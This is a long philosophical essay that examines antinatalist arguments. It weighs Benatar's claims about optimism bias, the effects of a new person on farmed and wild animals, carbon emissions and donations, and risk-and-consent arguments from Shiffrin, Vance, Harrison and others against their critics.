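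Benatar gives three psychological reasons why people would overrate their lives. The first is optimism, which psychologists call the Pollyanna principle. People recall more good events than bad ones, expect the future to go better than it does, and mostly believe they are happier than average. The second is adaptation. When people's circumstances get worse, they are miserable for a while, but then their expectations fall and their satisfaction recovers. The third is comparison. People judge their lives against other people's, so they overlook the troubles that everyone has. Benatar concedes that adaptation and comparison can also make people rate their lives too low, but he thinks optimism biases both towards higher ratings. He adds that evolution would favour this bias, since people who saw their lives clearly might be less keen to go on living and have children.

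The evidence on memory is mixed. Research on negativity bias cited by Contestabile finds that bad events are more memorable than good ones, influence our judgements more and are harder to get used to. Benatar needs almost the opposite, though both could be true if bad events hurt more when they happen and people still choose to dwell on the good ones. When people are asked about the previous day, which depends less on long-term memory, they also report more good feelings than bad.

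Adaptation is also a doubtful example of people misjudging their lives. A woman who loses the use of her legs may be desperate for a year and then come to enjoy her days about as much as before. If happiness is what matters, she is right to think her life has recovered. She is mistaken only if being able to walk would make her life better whether or not she misses it. Benatar can say that it would, but then he is relying on psychology and on a theory of welfare that many people reject.

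The national figures show that adaptation and comparison have limits. Average scores in Afghanistan fell by almost 2.7 points between the World Happiness Reports of 2013 and 2026, and Afghans have not adapted well enough to call their lives average. Helliwell and colleagues found that six factors, including income, health and having someone to count on, account for more than three-quarters of the variation in national scores. So people's ratings follow their circumstances, but this doesn't refute Benatar, because every ranking and trend would be the same if everybody overrated their life by two rungs.

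If everyone overrates their life by the same amount, the effect is the same as raising the neutral point. If the true neutral point is 3 and people overrate their lives by one rung, the share of bad lives is 18.4 per cent instead of 8.9, and the weight at which the total turns negative falls from 17 to 5. If they overrate by two rungs, that weight falls to 1.5. So with a neutral point of 3, a conditional antinatalist who gives bad lives a weight of 5 needs a bias of only about one rung. Benatar would need a bias of about three rungs to show that most lives are below the neutral point. The psychological research he cites suggests some upward bias, but not one nearly that large. A smaller bias would be enough if he set a higher standard for starting a life, but the argument for that standard isn't psychological.

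Many people would reply to Benatar that nobody is better placed to judge whether a life is worth living than the person living it. Helliwell and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they rank countries by people's ratings of their own lives. They don't use an index of income, health and other factors, because it would reflect the researchers' opinions about what matters.

How much authority people have about their own lives depends on what they are judging. A man may be wrong about how often he was in pain last year, and a diary could correct him. He is much harder to correct if he remembers the pain accurately and says the year was worth it because of his daughter's wedding. Benatar's reasons for distrusting such judgements apply mainly to the first kind. To overrule the second, he has to show that the man's values are mistaken or that optimism has distorted them too.

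Some philosophers infer from people's behaviour that their lives are worth living. In *Was lockdown life worth living?*, Lawford-Smith (2022) discusses the economist Partha Dasgupta's claim that even the hundreds of millions of malnourished and often ill people show that their lives are worth living by persistently wishing to go on living. She doubts that we can conclude this from the fact that people don't kill themselves, since suicide is difficult, painful, taboo and usually terrible for those left behind. She is right, and even a heartfelt wish to go on living shows at most that a life is worth continuing.

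Prospective parents have to decide long before their child can judge their own life, so they must rely on how people who seem likely to resemble the child judge theirs. For most couples these judgments are reassuring, but they come only from people who survived childhood and were well enough to answer a survey.

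## What a new person does to others

Parents who are confident that their child will have a good life still have to consider everyone else the child will affect, including animals and people not yet born. These effects are the E in the sum for a birth, H − wS + E, and some are much easier to estimate than others.

### Animals raised for food

A new person who eats meat adds to the number of animals that farmers raise and kill. Mohr (2012), in *Average and Total Numbers of Land Animals Who Died to Feed Americans*, calculated from 2011 data that 2,002 chickens, 66 turkeys and 28 pigs die for an American's lifetime diet. The website Animal Death Count (2012) also includes sea animals, by-catch and the fish that fish farms use as feed, and reaches a total of 16,000 animals per lifetime. Most people elsewhere eat less meat. The world totals for 2021 in Our World in Data's *How many animals get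 slaughtered every day?* (2023) come to about ten land animals per person that year, or some 700 over 70 years. Farmed fish roughly double that number, though estimates for fish are very uncertain.

The time animals spend on farms is a better measure of their suffering than the number of deaths, because a chicken may live for weeks and a cow for years. Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, estimated that farms hold about 20 billion birds and 4.5 billion mammals at any time. With seven billion people, that is nearly three birds and two-thirds of a mammal per person, so each person's share over a 70-year life is about 200 years of bird life and 45 years of mammal life. Our World in Data describes most of these lives as dismal. Pigs live in cramped and stressful conditions, and many chickens never have room to turn around.

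How much this matters depends on how a bird's misery compares with a person's. If a year on a poultry farm is a tenth as bad as a year of human misery, the 200 bird-years are as bad as 20 years of such misery, which could outweigh much of the happiness in an ordinary life. If it is a thousandth as bad, they are as bad as about ten weeks of human misery.

A child who never ate animal products would avoid causing most of this harm, so the objection depends on what the child eats. But parents can't guarantee what their child will eat as an adult, let alone what their grandchildren will. Tomasik writes in an essay for antinatalists on his website, Reducing Suffering, that even vegans kill several mammals a year through things like crop farming and road traffic.

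### Carbon emissions

Vance (2023), in *Procreation is Immoral on Environmental Grounds*, compares two American couples in their late twenties. The Greens have no children but consume two and a half times as much as the average American, so they will use up 250 years' worth of average consumption in their combined remaining 100 years. The Grays consume an average amount and have two children, so their own 100 years and their children's 150 also add up to 250 years' worth. Most environmentalists think the Greens act wrongly, and Vance concludes that the Grays do too.

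An obvious reply is that the Grays' consumption supports four lives and the Greens' only two. *Procreation vs. Consumption* (2023) weighs the main benefits of having children against those of other lifestyle choices. But Vance holds that we may not seriously harm some people to give pure benefits to others, so he would object to the Grays even if their children's happiness outweighed the damage.

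The damage is hard to estimate. At current rates, an average American emits about 1,135 tons of carbon dioxide in a lifetime. Vance cites a very rough estimate by Broome that one person's lifetime emissions destroy more than six months of healthy human life. Vance also cites an estimate by the philosopher John Nolt that an average American's emissions cause serious suffering or death for two future people. If the loss is close to six months, it is less than one per cent of the emitter's own lifespan, and a happy child's life would easily outweigh it in the sum. If Nolt is right, the harm could be greater than all the good in the child's life. A child born now will emit less than 1,135 tons if her country cuts its emissions while she is alive, so this objection weakens as energy becomes cleaner.

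Some calculations make parents responsible for much more. Murtaugh and Schlax attributed more than 9,400 tons to each American child by including a share of her descendants' emissions. Critics object that this counts the same emissions against both parents and children. Vance replies with the case of a mob boss who sends a henchman to take a man's kneecaps. Both the boss and the henchman are responsible for the loss of two kneecaps, even though the victim lost only two in total. Vance is right about blame, but anyone who counts the descendants' emissions in E should also count their happiness and the good they do, which critics of large families rarely include.

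Another objection is that saving a drowning American child also adds about 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide, yet nobody thinks the rescue is wrong. Vance answers that our reasons to protect people from harm are much stronger than our reasons to benefit them. We may break a woman's arm while pulling her out of the path of a car, but not while pushing her into a booth that will make her superhumanly strong. This explains why saving a life differs from creating one, but Vance admits it leaves unclear whether we must rescue a child who will later cause serious harm.

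Vance prefers to suppose that one person's emissions make no difference, since an average American emits less in a lifetime than humanity does in a second. Having a child would then be wrong because it contributes to a harmful collective action. It would be like joining, just for the exercise, four people who are pushing an occupied car off a cliff when three could do it. This makes it easier to justify the rescue, but if a child's emissions do no harm, they add nothing to E. His argument is then about complicity, and someone who judges births by their effects has no reason to accept it.

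### Money and time

Rachels (2013), in *The Immorality of Having Children*, argues that the money parents spend on a child would do so much more good if given to poverty relief that having the child is wrong. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income family would spend about $227,000 on a child born in 2010, not including university. Rachels cites a 2006 estimate that vaccination saves a life for every $205 spent, so $227,000 would save more than 1,100 lives. Even if saving a life costs $5,000, the money would save about 45.

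Rachels calls this the Famine Relief Argument against Having Children, after Peter Singer's argument that we should give up luxuries to help the poor. *OK to Have Kids?* (2013), a blog post about the paper, suggests "Opportunity Cost Argument" as a more reasonable name. The argument doesn't require giving suffering great weight or having a low opinion of human life. Rachels believes that adding happy people makes the world better, but that saving many lives is better than creating one.

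Unlike the harm to animals, the opportunity cost to the poor arises only if the parents would otherwise have given the money away. One writer, in a 2021 essay from the Prindle Institute, had expected to donate well over half of a lifetime's income, but then married and planned to have children, and expects to do less good for the poor as a result. This couple's decision has an opportunity cost, but there would be none for a couple who would otherwise have spent the money on a larger house. Rachels accepts that remaining childless is only the beginning of a generous life, just as not smoking is only the beginning of a healthy one.

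Rachels also considers the objection that it is too much to ask people to give up parenthood. When he wrote, expert opinion on how children affect their parents' happiness ranged from very little effect to a medium-sized negative one. Childless couples also tend to be better educated and to earn more, which could explain why they are happier, though he doubts it explains everything. He makes an exception for people who want children so badly that they can't choose otherwise. This research suggests that the parents' part of E is small and may be negative, though Vance thinks early losses may often give way to later happiness or a greater sense of purpose.

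*Famine, Affluence, and Procreation* (Benatar 2020) sets a dilemma for those who accept Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. If giving up parenthood is not a comparable sacrifice, affluent people should at present give it up for the sake of the poor. Benatar calls this position "anti-natalism lite", because nobody would need to remain childless to end poverty if all affluent people gave what they should. If giving up parenthood is a comparable sacrifice, then giving up many other expensive projects that people care about probably is too, and the affluent owe the poor much less than Singer believes. This is a good argument against Singer's followers, but most people will happily accept that they owe less.

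### Care and work

A new person also prevents suffering. She may nurse the sick, look after her ageing parents or invent something useful, and she adds to the economic benefits that pronatalists stress. Contestabile, who generally favours fewer births, accepts that a shrinking population could leave hospitals and nursing homes short of carers.

There is no good estimate of how much suffering an average person prevents, and adding up the suffering she relieves would overstate it. Rachels measures the good an act does by how much better things are than they would have been without it. A nurse who relieves the pain of 5,000 patients doesn't prevent all that pain, because if she had never been born, the hospital would probably have hired someone else. Her contribution is the good that would have been lost if that person had left a different job to take hers, or if the post had stayed empty. Personal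 care is harder to replace. A woman who visits her lonely father every week may do more good for him than any number of professionals could, but if she had never existed, he would not have been her father.

### Fewer wild animals

People also take land and food from wild animals, and Tomasik thinks this may matter more than everything that happens on farms. He starts from an estimate of 10¹⁸ insects and supposes that human activity has reduced their number by 10 per cent:

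10¹⁸ × 0.1 = 10¹⁷ fewer insects at any time

10¹⁷ ÷ 7 billion people ≈ 14 million fewer insects per person

Each year of a person's life therefore prevents about 14 million years of insect life. His Reducing Suffering essay assumes about ten painful deaths per year of insect life, because most insects live briefly. Over an American lifetime of 79 years, one birth would then prevent some 11 billion insects from living and dying.

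Tomasik's comparison of this effect with the harm to farmed animals depends on how much an insect counts. If animals count in proportion to their neurons, and a year on a farm is five times as bad as a year in the wild, farmed birds and mammals together suffer about a thirtieth as much as the missing insects would have. If animals count in proportion to their body mass, cattle alone suffer nearly as much as the missing insects would have, and adding pigs and chickens could make the farmed animals' suffering greater. If insects don't count at all, he finds that the effects on birds and mammals roughly cancel, because about 50 billion fewer of them live in the wild and the suffering on farms is equivalent to that of about 48 billion wild ones.

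The figure of 10 per cent is a cautious guess. One study found that invertebrate populations had fallen by 45 per cent in 40 years, but Tomasik distrusts such large declines because plant growth, which ultimately feeds these animals, has fallen much less. Dividing by seven billion is a bigger problem because it gives the average effect of everyone alive, while a couple need to know the effect of one more person, who may be born where farmers cleared the forest long ago.

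*Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, a 2025 blog post, suggests that each of us may prevent five quadrillion insects from existing, nearly half a million times Tomasik's figure for an American birth. It also lists reasons why humans could eventually increase insect numbers instead. Warmer regions have more insects, and small, fast-breeding animals tend to survive mass extinctions best. The post concludes that humans probably reduce insect numbers in the long run too, since damaged ecosystems can take millions of years to recover.

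This counts in favour of having a child only if wild lives are mostly bad. If a typical insect enjoyed its life more than it suffered, a totalist would have to regard the loss of 11 billion insects as an enormous harm. The main reason to think that wild lives are bad is that most animals have far more young than can survive, so a typical animal dies soon after birth, often by starving or being eaten. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, argues that nobody can show whether wild lives are good or bad on balance, using the example of weighing hours of eating grass against five minutes of being eaten alive. An evolutionary model that once seemed to show that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature contained an error, and the corrected model leaves the question open.

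The answer also depends on the weight given to suffering. With a high enough weight, wild animals' lives are bad even if they contain more happiness than suffering, and under strict negative utilitarianism it is better to prevent any life that contains suffering. This is awkward for conditional antinatalists, because giving suffering more weight makes the child's own life look worse but also makes the billions of lives she would prevent look worse, which may strengthen the case for having her.

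### How one term can decide the total

Suppose we know everything about a child except how she affects wild animals. At a weight of 4 on suffering, her own life has a value of −12, like that of the average child in the hundred births. Her effects on others, in invented figures, are 15 units of harm to farmed animals, 5 units of harm through her emissions, and 12 units of good through her work and care. The total is −20, so a conditional antinatalist opposes her birth.

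Now we add the wild animals, using Tomasik's 14 million years of insect life for each year that she lives. Over a life of about 70 years she prevents roughly a billion. Suppose that a year of insect life is very slightly bad or very slightly good, by one ten-millionth of a unit after any weighting:

| | Insect lives slightly bad | Insect lives neutral | Insect lives slightly good |
|---|---|---|---|
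| Everything except wild animals | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| A billion years of insect life prevented | +100 | 0 | −100 |
| Total | +80 | −20 | −120 |

The total is positive if a year of insect life has a welfare below minus one fifty-millionth of a unit. Each good human life in the hundred births contains 10 units of suffering, 500 million times that amount. Nobody can measure an insect's welfare that precisely, and it is uncertain whether insects feel anything.

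Someone can leave insects out if they are sure that insects don't matter, or treat the expected effect on them as zero if they think insects' lives are as likely to be good as bad, and by the same amount. Either way, the total returns to −20, but only because of a judgement about insects that has nothing to do with how children's lives go.

Reducing Suffering also argues that a larger population would probably develop the technology to colonise space sooner, and that colonies could contain far more suffering than Earth does. Tomasik thinks this could outweigh the effect on wild animals, which would reverse the sign of the net effect again. He adds that how much a future society cares about suffering matters more than how soon it arrives, and doubts that anyone can calculate a birth's net effect on all future suffering.

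### Reducing suffering and opposing births

Vinding objects to treating the two aims as one. He borrows an example about Oliver, who claims that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. We should suspect that he is fitting his reasons to a conclusion he already likes. Vinding is equally suspicious when people who want to reduce suffering for all sentient beings conclude that the best way is to urge people not to have children. They have very many other options, and if Tomasik is right about wild animals, urging childlessness may even increase suffering.

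He instead advises people who want less suffering to study how best to reduce it, try to avert the worst possible futures, and cooperate with people who have other values, since conflict is one of the main ways such futures could come about. He suggests that antinatalists might do better to argue against the reproduction of wild animals, most of which die young. In *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* (2015), he had already argued that humanity must engage with the world to minimise suffering rather than opt out of it.

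An antinatalist can accept most of this advice, because it is about what to campaign for. A man who stops beating his dog doesn't have to show that this is the best way to help animals. Likewise, a couple can refrain from having a child because of what would happen to that child. But antinatalists who judge a birth only by its effect on total suffering can't reply this way, and have to show that births increase the total.

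Contestabile argues that new people now add to the suffering of others. He expects the world's population to keep growing until the second half of this century. In his optimistic scenario, competition and specialisation improve health care, and the average level of suffering falls. In his pessimistic scenario, growth leads to shortages, mass migration, social conflict and war. He thinks the pessimistic scenario is more likely, but he allows that antinatalists may achieve nothing by having fewer children. If food is scarce, for example, other families may then be able to feed more children.

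His scenarios concern human populations, so they don't address Tomasik's argument that the effect on animals is far larger. They also compare average suffering, whereas a couple adding up the effects of one birth need to know how the total would change. Still, they make it reasonable to think that another birth at present does more harm than good to human beings, though economists who expect a larger population to bring more ideas and better care would dispute this.

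### Should compassionate people have children?

If antinatalist arguments persuade mainly compassionate people, other people will raise most of the next generation. According to Benatar, Singer fears that the future won't be good if people who care about others stop having children while people who don't care continue. Philosophical Vegan Wiki's *Antinatalism* argues by analogy that if coin collectors had ten times as many children as everyone else, coin collecting would become the dominant hobby within a few generations. Tomasik thinks antinatalists' children would probably care more about suffering than average, because of their genes and upbringing, so having them might reduce suffering in the long run.

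Benatar answers that if altruism comes mainly from upbringing, altruists can adopt. If it comes partly from genes, their own child may not inherit it, and an adopted child may have it anyway. Money spent on a child of their own certainly won't go to the poor, whereas the child's altruism is speculative. The more children other altruists have, the less any one couple can claim that the future needs theirs.

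Contestabile adds that a compassionate dynasty is unrealistic, since a parent's genetic contribution halves with each generation and circumstances change. He also thinks it morally questionable to make children take part in a project with immense risks and an uncertain outcome. Rachels asks readers to compare the number of well-meaning parents with the number of great humanitarians. He imagines a child raised to improve the world who decides that the best way to do it is to have children and raise them properly, and whose children might decide the same.

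These replies work well against a couple's hope that their child will be a great benefactor, but less well against the claim that a slightly more compassionate population would, over centuries, treat people and animals better, since that requires only a small average difference between families. But one couple's child would then make only a small difference, and the couple would have to weigh that against the child's own suffering and the other good they could do. Tomasik takes the claim seriously but still suggests that antinatalists who are very active in reducing suffering may want to remain childless, because raising a child takes so much time and money.

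## Is it wrong to impose the risk of a bad life?

Few couples can tell whether their child would raise or lower the total amount of suffering in the world, and no couple can if the suffering of insects counts. Some philosophers think that parents may wrong the child whatever the effect on that total. A man who pushes a stranger into a swimming pool because she looks overheated does something wrong even if she enjoys the swim, since the decision was hers to make. Having a child is a far larger decision, and parents make it for someone they cannot ask.

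### Gold from the sky

Seana Shiffrin gave the best-known version of this thought in a 1999 article on wrongful life suits. In these suits people, usually with congenital disabilities, seek damages for the burdens of having been born. Shiffrin distinguished harming people to protect them from harming them to benefit them, a distinction Vance uses in his environmental argument. A rescuer may break a drowning man's arm while pulling him out, although the broken arm is still a harm to him even if he ends up better off. But it seems wrong to break an unconscious patient's arm to give him a superb memory or twenty extra IQ points. Shiffrin called such goods pure benefits, meaning that they neither remove nor prevent any harm.

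Shiffrin's main example is a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with people on a nearby island. They are already comfortably off, and he cannot contact them. He flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, taking care to miss everybody. One cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who admits that he has gained overall. Shiffrin still found this disturbing in a way that the rescue is not. She thought parents resemble Wealthy, because nobody needs to be rescued by being born. In her view, the good things in life are pure benefits to the child, and parents expose the child to serious harm to provide them.

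Shiffrin called having children morally problematic but did not conclude that it is generally wrong. She thought parents owe their children support to make up for the burdens of life. Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, doubts that this support is enough, since compensating someone afterwards doesn't make the harm permissible. Without Shiffrin's qualification, the principle condemns nearly every birth, because every life contains serious harm and no birth saves the child from anything.

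Taken strictly, though, the principle also condemns some ordinary parenting. Andes (2021), in *The Ethics of Procreation and Parenthood in Affluent Nations*, imagines a relative who will leave a girl an inheritance only if she learns two foreign languages. Her parents may surely make her study, although she would come to no harm without the languages or the money. In a similar case from Singh, a tour leader wakes sleeping train passengers with a mild electric shock so that they don't miss a glorious sunset. Few of them would complain, but they would if the shock left burns. He concludes that the severity of the harm matters, and that even many antinatalists would accept births if the harms of a typical life were trivial. This makes the objection to having children conditional, though the condition for accepting births is very demanding.

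Andes also objects that hardly any benefit is pure, since a superb memory might help a woman identify the driver who ran her over. This is true of benefits to people who already exist, but it doesn't help justify having a child, because she is in no danger before she is conceived.

The Argentine philosopher Julio Cabrera objects that parents manipulate their child by creating her for their own reasons and putting her in a situation she can leave only by dying. Unlike an objection about risk, this one would remain however safe life became. It fairly describes a couple who want somebody to inherit the farm. It is less convincing about a couple who want a child to love and to help find her own way, because using people is wrong mainly when it ignores what is good for them.

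### Barry's virus

Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, adds numbers to Shiffrin's principle. Unlike Benatar, he accepts that many, if not most, people benefit overall from being born. In his example, everybody dies suddenly at 40. Barry, an amateur gene editor, makes a contagious virus that would extend lives by 80 years on average. He has no time to ask anyone, and he releases it knowing that it will cause a quarter of humanity to suffer something horrific, such as multiple sclerosis, disabling pain, or an urge to murder or rape. Vance expects many readers to think this wrong, even though most of the two billion victims may still gain overall. He argues that parents do the same to their children.

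Suppose instead that the cure is a pill, and a couple in Barry's world are deciding whether to give it to their newborn daughter, who will otherwise die at 40. Many parents would give it to her despite the one in four risk, and few people would blame them. Barry probably shocks us because he overrides billions of adults who have their own views about their bodies. Vance thinks that parents are worse than Barry, because Barry at least saves people from an early death, while parents only confer a pure benefit. But this argument again relies on Shiffrin's distinction, so anyone who rejects that distinction has little reason to find the comparison with Barry persuasive. Vance also gives a less careful version of Shiffrin's example, in which the gold falls on impoverished children. Money that lifts a child out of poverty removes a harm, so it isn't a pure benefit.

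He gives two further reasons against having children. Parents have a duty to ensure that their child is very likely to have a life above some minimum standard, and a duty not to be complicit in what the child may do to others.

### The one in four

These are the chances that Vance gives for a child born in the United States:

| Harm to the child | Chance | Harm done by the child | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
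| Severe physical violence by a partner | 29% | Physically abusing a partner | 14% |
| Rape | 12% | Rape | 3% |
| Disabling chronic pain | 8.5% | Physically or sexually abusing a child | 3% |
| Severe child abuse | 6.75% | Murder | 0.5% |
| Suicide | 1.6% | | |
| A seriously disabling disease | 1.5% | | |
| Being murdered | 0.7% | | |
| Death before age five | 0.65% | | |
| Sum | 60.7% | Sum | 20.5% |

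Together they come to 81.2 per cent. One person may suffer several of these harms, and some reports may be mistaken, so he lowers the figure to "at least 25%", which he considers very conservative.

The largest item in Vance's estimate of how many people have a "truly harrowing" life comes from a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is the average of the 32.5 per cent of women and 24.6 per cent of men who said that a partner had ever kicked them, hit them with a fist, choked them, used a knife on them or done something similar. Such violence is certainly common. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Leemis, Friar and colleagues, 2022), which includes stalking and sexual violence but requires that the abuse had some impact on the victim, reports 41 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men. But Vance's figure counts a woman whose boyfriend kicked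 her once the same as a woman whose husband beat her for twenty years, because it measures only whether someone has ever suffered such violence.

For the next largest figure, the 14 per cent who abuse a partner, Vance found no data on perpetrators, so he assumed that there are half as many of them as victims. He did the same for people who abuse children.

Vance's 12 per cent figure for rape is the average of one in five women and one in 26 men. Those figures appear to include attempts, because an earlier round of the same survey, with very similar results, counted them. PreventConnect's *CDC releases 2015 data on intimate partner and sexual violence* (2018) reports that 21.3 per cent of women had experienced "completed or attempted rape", and KASAP's *CDC Data Brief* gives nearly 3 per cent for men. The chance of being raped is therefore lower than 12 per cent, though an attempt can be traumatic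 too. Vance also estimated the number of rapists from the number of victims, so that estimate is uncertain for the same reason.

Some of his other figures may be too low. The 1.5 per cent for disabling diseases counts people who have one now, and the chance of developing an illness of old age, such as Parkinson's, over a long life is higher. He also notes that victims of violence may hide it from interviewers.

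If we leave out violence by partners, the rates of harm to the child add up to 31.7 per cent. The share of people who suffer at least one of these harms could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if the victims overlap as much as possible, to 31.7 per cent, if they don't overlap at all. So 25 per cent is possible but not conservative.

The harms also differ greatly in how much of a life they spoil. When both parents have the most common form of dwarfism, their child has a 25 per cent chance of having a severe and usually fatal form of the condition. Vance accepts that his argument implies these couples should not have children, and replies that it implies the same for everyone else. But if every couple ran a 25 per cent risk of a comparable harm, we would expect people to see the two situations as similar, and hardly anyone does. A baby who dies at nine days old has lost nearly everything that makes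 a life worth starting, while a woman who leaves a violent boyfriend at 22 may go on to have fifty good years.

Vance allows parents to impose a negligible risk, just as we allow people to drive sober but not drunk. He thinks having children could become permissible if people cured diseases, ended poverty and prevented enough violence. He is therefore a conditional antinatalist, but he never says how low the risk would have to be.

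### Would the child agree?

Many parents would reply that the child will be glad they had her. Philosophers call this an appeal to hypothetical consent. A surgeon may amputate an unconscious woman's leg to save her life, because she would agree if he could ask her. Rivka Weinberg, who defends having children under certain conditions, wrote that "most informed, competent agents seem to regard life as a reasonable risk".

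Singh separates two versions of the appeal. The first rests on what this particular person would agree to, given her own values. Parents can't know this, since even siblings often want very different things. The second rests on what any reasonable person ought to agree to. He thinks this version can justify compulsory schooling and cigarette taxes, because ignorance and lung disease are serious harms, but he denies that it can justify imposing grave harms for the sake of a pure benefit.

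Vance lists four things that make it easier to assume consent: the harm prevents a worse one, it is minor, it is temporary, and we know something about the person's values. The first three usually hold when a rescuer breaks someone's arm, but none of them hold when parents have a child. Vance also borrows an example from Harman about a woman who becomes pregnant through rape and loves the child. She may prefer what happened over never having had the child, but that doesn't mean she consents to the rape.

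Harman's example shows that being glad of the result of a wrong doesn't excuse it. But we know that the rape was wrong without asking how the woman felt years later, because the rapist overrode her will. With a birth, we are still trying to find out whether there was a wrong. The number of people who are content with their lives is surely relevant to that, although Häyry and Sukenick (2023), in *Imposing a Lifestyle*, distrust such contentment when upbringing has taught people to see their lives favourably.

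Shiffrin pointed out that some people regret having been born, and doubted that they are all unreasonable. The risk is harder to justify to them. A doctor couldn't enrol unconscious patients in a dangerous experiment just because nine in ten people say they would volunteer. But unlike the patients, a child has nothing to lose by being conceived, even if she later suffers.

One might also object that nobody can violate the rights of a child who doesn't exist yet. Vance answers with another of Shiffrin's examples, in which someone hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets it to explode in seven years. The children it kills were not yet born when the bomber hid it, but he has violated their rights, so an act can violate rights that people acquire later. But living children can enjoy a right not to be blown up, whereas nobody could ever enjoy a right to be consulted before conception. An antinatalist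 may see this as a reason to create nobody, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the right exists.

### Risks that parents take

David DeGrazia, who rejects the antinatalist conclusion, points out that parents often burden their children for the sake of pure benefits, for example by pushing them to become outstanding musicians. He adds that having a child usually only exposes her to the harms of life rather than inflicting them on her. Parents also expose their children to the risk of harm whenever they let them join the Scouts, play a team sport or ride in a car, and this usually isn't wrong.

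Vance replies that no parent may send a daughter to Girl Scouts knowing that one scout in eight will be raped and one in twelve will develop disabling pain, however wonderful the Scouts are. That is plainly right, but the example concentrates a lifetime's risks in a single activity. A 25 per cent risk spread evenly over 80 years is about one in 14,500 per week, and parents accept small weekly risks for much smaller benefits than a week of life. Still, many small risks can add up to one that nobody should take, and the Scouts example doesn't show whether a lifetime's risks do.

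Weinberg proposes conditions under which parents may impose this risk. According to Häyry and Sukenick, she compares sperm and eggs to hazardous material, which people must handle with the utmost care. Her first condition is that parents should want a child in order to love and raise her. Her second, in her 2016 book, is that the parents could rationally accept the risk as a condition of their own birth, in return for permission to have children at the same risk. A couple who both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease would probably fail this test. Most other couples would probably pass, even if Vance's figure of 25 per cent were right, since many of the people he counts still have lives worth living.

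The second condition stops parents from taking a risk on the child's behalf that they would refuse for themselves. But the child might have refused that risk, because reasonable people can differ in how cautious they are.

Andes allows financially secure people in rich countries to have children if they can reasonably expect the child's life to contain more benefits than harms, and if they will teach her to cope with tragedy. At most, he thinks, they must also prepare her to leave the world better than it would have been without her. He counts it against a man who fathers a child in his eighties, as the novelist Saul Bellow did, that he won't be there to give her this support. Teaching resilience prepares a child well for bereavement and illness in adult life, but it does nothing for a child who dies at three. Andes accepts that parents wrong a child who cannot live long enough to benefit.

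### What the parents want

Having children is one of the main things many people want from life. People who speak of a right to reproduce usually mean that this desire, together with people's control over their own bodies, is enough to make having children permissible. Vance replies that a right to drive home doesn't include a right to drive home drunk. Some object that giving up parenthood is too much to ask. Vance answers with the case of a man who will lose his dream job unless he clears a boulder from the road by rolling it into a crowded area, where it has a 25 per cent chance of killing or maiming someone. He argues that we may refuse to make great sacrifices to help people, but not when refusing means endangering them.

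In both comparisons, the people at risk get nothing in return and would otherwise have been safe, whereas a child gets a life and would not exist without the risk. The comparisons better fit the people whom the child might hurt. Vance imagines a woman, Karen, who screens her embryos with an almost perfect predictor, discards all the law-abiding ones, and keeps one future rapist and one future murderer. He then asks how low the risk would have to be to be permissible, since by his figures an American child has a 15 to 20 per cent chance of committing a grave act of violence.

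Part of what horrifies us about Karen is that she could have had children who would hurt nobody, and chose not to. Ordinary parents have no such choice, and they can do a great deal to raise a child who isn't violent. More than two-thirds of the 20.5 per cent comes from the assumed number of people who abuse a partner. The remaining risk is a reason for caution, but it should be weighed against the good the child may do for others, unless we think parents may never risk harming some people to benefit others.

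Vance also argues that readers who are still undecided should not have children, because we should refrain from an act when it is clear that refraining is permissible but not clear that the act is. For example, a junkyard worker who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a child has climbed into the next car shouldn't crush it. But the worker loses only a few minutes by checking, while a couple who follow the same rule may lose what they most want from life. And Tännsjö defends a duty to have children, so not everyone agrees that staying childless is always permissible.

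### Duties that need a victim

Harrison, in *Antinatalism, Asymmetry, and an Ethic of Prima Facie Duties* (2012), reaches a stricter verdict without using statistics. He begins from the idea behind Eve's and Zeke's complaints, and holds that we have a duty only if failing to fulfil it would wrong somebody. On this view, a couple have no duty to create the pleasures in a happy child's life, but they have a duty to prevent her suffering by not having her.

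Harrison thinks it may be right to impose 10 units of suffering on an existing person to give her 1,000 units of pleasure, because the duty to promote her pleasure competes with the duty to spare her pain. He thinks we have no such duty to promote a possible child's pleasure, so even 10 units of suffering in her life would be a decisive reason not to create her. He adds a duty not to affect people seriously without their prior consent. If a hacker bets your savings on a horse and it wins, you may be delighted, but the hacker has still wronged you. In Harrison's view, only duties to other people can justify having a child, for example when the child's bone marrow would save a relative from terrible suffering, and he thinks such cases are rare.

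This view is very close to unconditional antinatalism, since the duty about consent would apply even to a painless life. It has advantages over Benatar's argument. Harrison can grant that life is a great benefit, and he can easily explain why his view gives nobody a reason to die, because we have duties to promote the pleasures of people who already exist.

Harrison's argument assumes that only a duty can outweigh a duty. Pummer's permitting reasons are a counterexample, because you may let a stranger die to save your own legs, although you have no duty to save your legs. Harrison could reply that such reasons can justify failing to help people, but not harming them. But he concedes in a footnote that suffering is less bad in a life that contains much pleasure. Otherwise it would be worse to create somebody with 20 units of suffering and 100 of pleasure than somebody with 10 of each, which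 he finds absurd. If pleasure can weaken the duty, he needs to explain why enough pleasure can't make it too weak to forbid having the child.

### One couple's decision

Smyth argues in *What Is the Question to which Anti-Natalism Is the Answer?* that even a sound verdict about births in general may not show anyone what to do. A woman deciding whether to have a child asks whether she is ready, whether she can support a child and how having one will affect her relationship. Philosophers mostly tell her which kinds of act, or which possible worlds, are best. Smyth thinks they should also explain to her how she could act on their verdict and why it should outweigh everything else she cares about. For example, it is hard to see why the climate should decide the matter for her when her child will make no noticeable difference to it.

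Smyth thinks a woman may have another kind of reason to have a child, which he calls existential grounding. An experience is existentially grounding for someone who would cite it on her deathbed to explain why her life had been worth living. He quotes an essay by a mother, Krause, who sits with her small son by the fire in autumn and thinks about how he will grow up and leave home. Smyth thinks talk of rights and permissions leaves out what having a child means to her. He doesn't claim that such reasons give her a right to have children, or that they outweigh moral ones.

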